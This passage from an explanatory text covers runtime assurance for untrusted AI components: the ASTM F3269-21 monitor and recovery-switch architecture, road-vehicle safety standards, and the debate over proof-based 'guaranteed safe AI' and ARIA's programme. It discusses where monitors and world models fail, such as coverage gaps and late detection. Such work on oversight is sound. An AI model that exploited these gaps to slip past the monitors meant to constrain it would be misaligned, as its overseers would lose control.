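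ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns this idea into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM lists this edition as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

The standard surrounds an untrusted "complex function", which may be a neural network, with four trusted components. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor watches for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function can take over, and a switch connects either the complex function or the recovery function to the aircraft. The trusted components must reach the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but the complex function need not. The manufacturer can update the complex function after certification with little need for new approval.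 Under this approach, engineers could retrain a shielded agent without repeating the whole safety case.

Several requirements correspond to premises of the shield's guarantee. One, which corresponds to the premise about the observer, is that the input manager must check all data for consistency with known models of behaviour and report their accuracy and delay. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre. For the drone, that includes the milliseconds the shield takes to decide and the time the drone takes to slow down.

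The standard also asks where the protection works. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the set of operating points at which recovery function $i$ is assured to keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the set at which monitor $j$ is assured to detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. A winding route between buildings may lie in the winding gaps of this set, since the standard allows it to consist of disconnected pieces.

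Read literally, the formula counts a point as covered if any monitor and any recovery function work there. Over a lake, the drone's height monitor may work while its monitor for other aircraft doesn't, and the formula would still count the lake as covered. Computing coverage separately for each hazard avoids this.

ASTM asks for an acceptable rate of false alarms, which is a weaker requirement than minimal interference. It also warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. It doesn't say how many flights make a model credible, and leaves that to "acceptable engineering practices".

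The standard's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may lose consciousness or become disoriented. When impact is imminent, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Learning components have also flown with such protection. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer and colleagues that used runtime assurance with a neural network for collision avoidance. Nobody seems to have published an assurance case for a shielded reinforcement learning agent that covers all five premises. This may be because the field is young. Könighofer and colleagues describe the applications to robotics and driving as first steps.

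### Standards for automated driving

Two standards for road vehicles address the assumptions that a proof relies on but does not establish. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a component fault, for instance when a camera works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. A shield can help with a known hazard once that hazard is in the specification and the model, but it offers no protection against a hazard missing from both.

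UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires an assurance case for the whole autonomous vehicle but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. After deployment, developers must keep collecting data that could show an assumption in the case to be false. For a shielded car, a suitable measure would be the number of observed steps that the environment model excludes. Neither standard requires a proof, and a developer who has one still needs evidence about the road.

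### The dispute over proof-based safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument to AI systems much more capable than a delivery drone. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, that others can check. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow more behaviors than can really occur. A shield relies on the same three parts, but here the environment may include people, markets and living cells.

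They support the proposal with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Andrew Dickson, by contrast, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that structural models give engineers estimates of how likely a bridge is to fail, and that nobody mistakes these estimates for guarantees.

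Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the total risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce a failure rate of 50 percent only to about 40 percent. The drone's table also has a small proved term and larger terms that the proof doesn't affect.

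In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof relative to a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into asking what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that needs nothing more is then sound. The tank's model likewise bounds the outflow without predicting it. She also proposes monitoring the model at runtime and keeping a simple backup controller ready, as in Simplex. The proof for the advanced controller then has to cover only the next couple of steps, because the backup can still take over after that.

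This reply works only if a model broad enough to be true still leaves the system something safe to do. If the drone's model allows gusts stronger than its motors can counter, the model may be true, but the winning region contains no state in which the drone is flying. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful models of this kind exist for the problems that matter, and calls the claim that they do "risible". He adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, but this is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. Still, the monitor can detect a wrong model too late, as it did for the train with worn brakes, and the backup controller needs a valid model too.

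Ammann narrows the dispute by limiting the proposal to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics. She considers it suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson's hardest example, whether a piece of synthetic DNA could harm someone, is a borderline case. He thinks answering it would require simulating a human body for years. Ammann would check only whether a virus's proteins could let it enter human cells, and reject anything that might, including some useful therapies. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, would have the synthesis machine accept only sequences that a safety board has approved. His version is the easiest to verify because the machine needs no model of the body, but it relies on the board's judgement.

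Omohundro's general answer, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter replies that this works for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors against each other, but that proving the program harms nothing elsewhere would require a description of everything it might affect.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes making the world model easier to check by having agents learn models whose abstraction error engineers can measure. Engineers could then put a number on the model's term in the sum, though they would still have to estimate it from samples. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can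 also lead to dangerous decisions.

The largest practical attempt so far, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved away from physical systems. The programme, which Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs, was meant to show AI controlling such systems under quantitative guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency cancelled the second funding call for these applications and turned to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI has advanced faster than he expected and that results in information technology come sooner.

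Neither reason implies that physical models are impossible to validate, but the change removes a planned test of whether they can be. The critics' objection is also easier to answer for software, since engineers can often describe a program's surroundings exactly. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. The physical projects already under way will run to their scheduled end, and the programme closes at the end of 2027.
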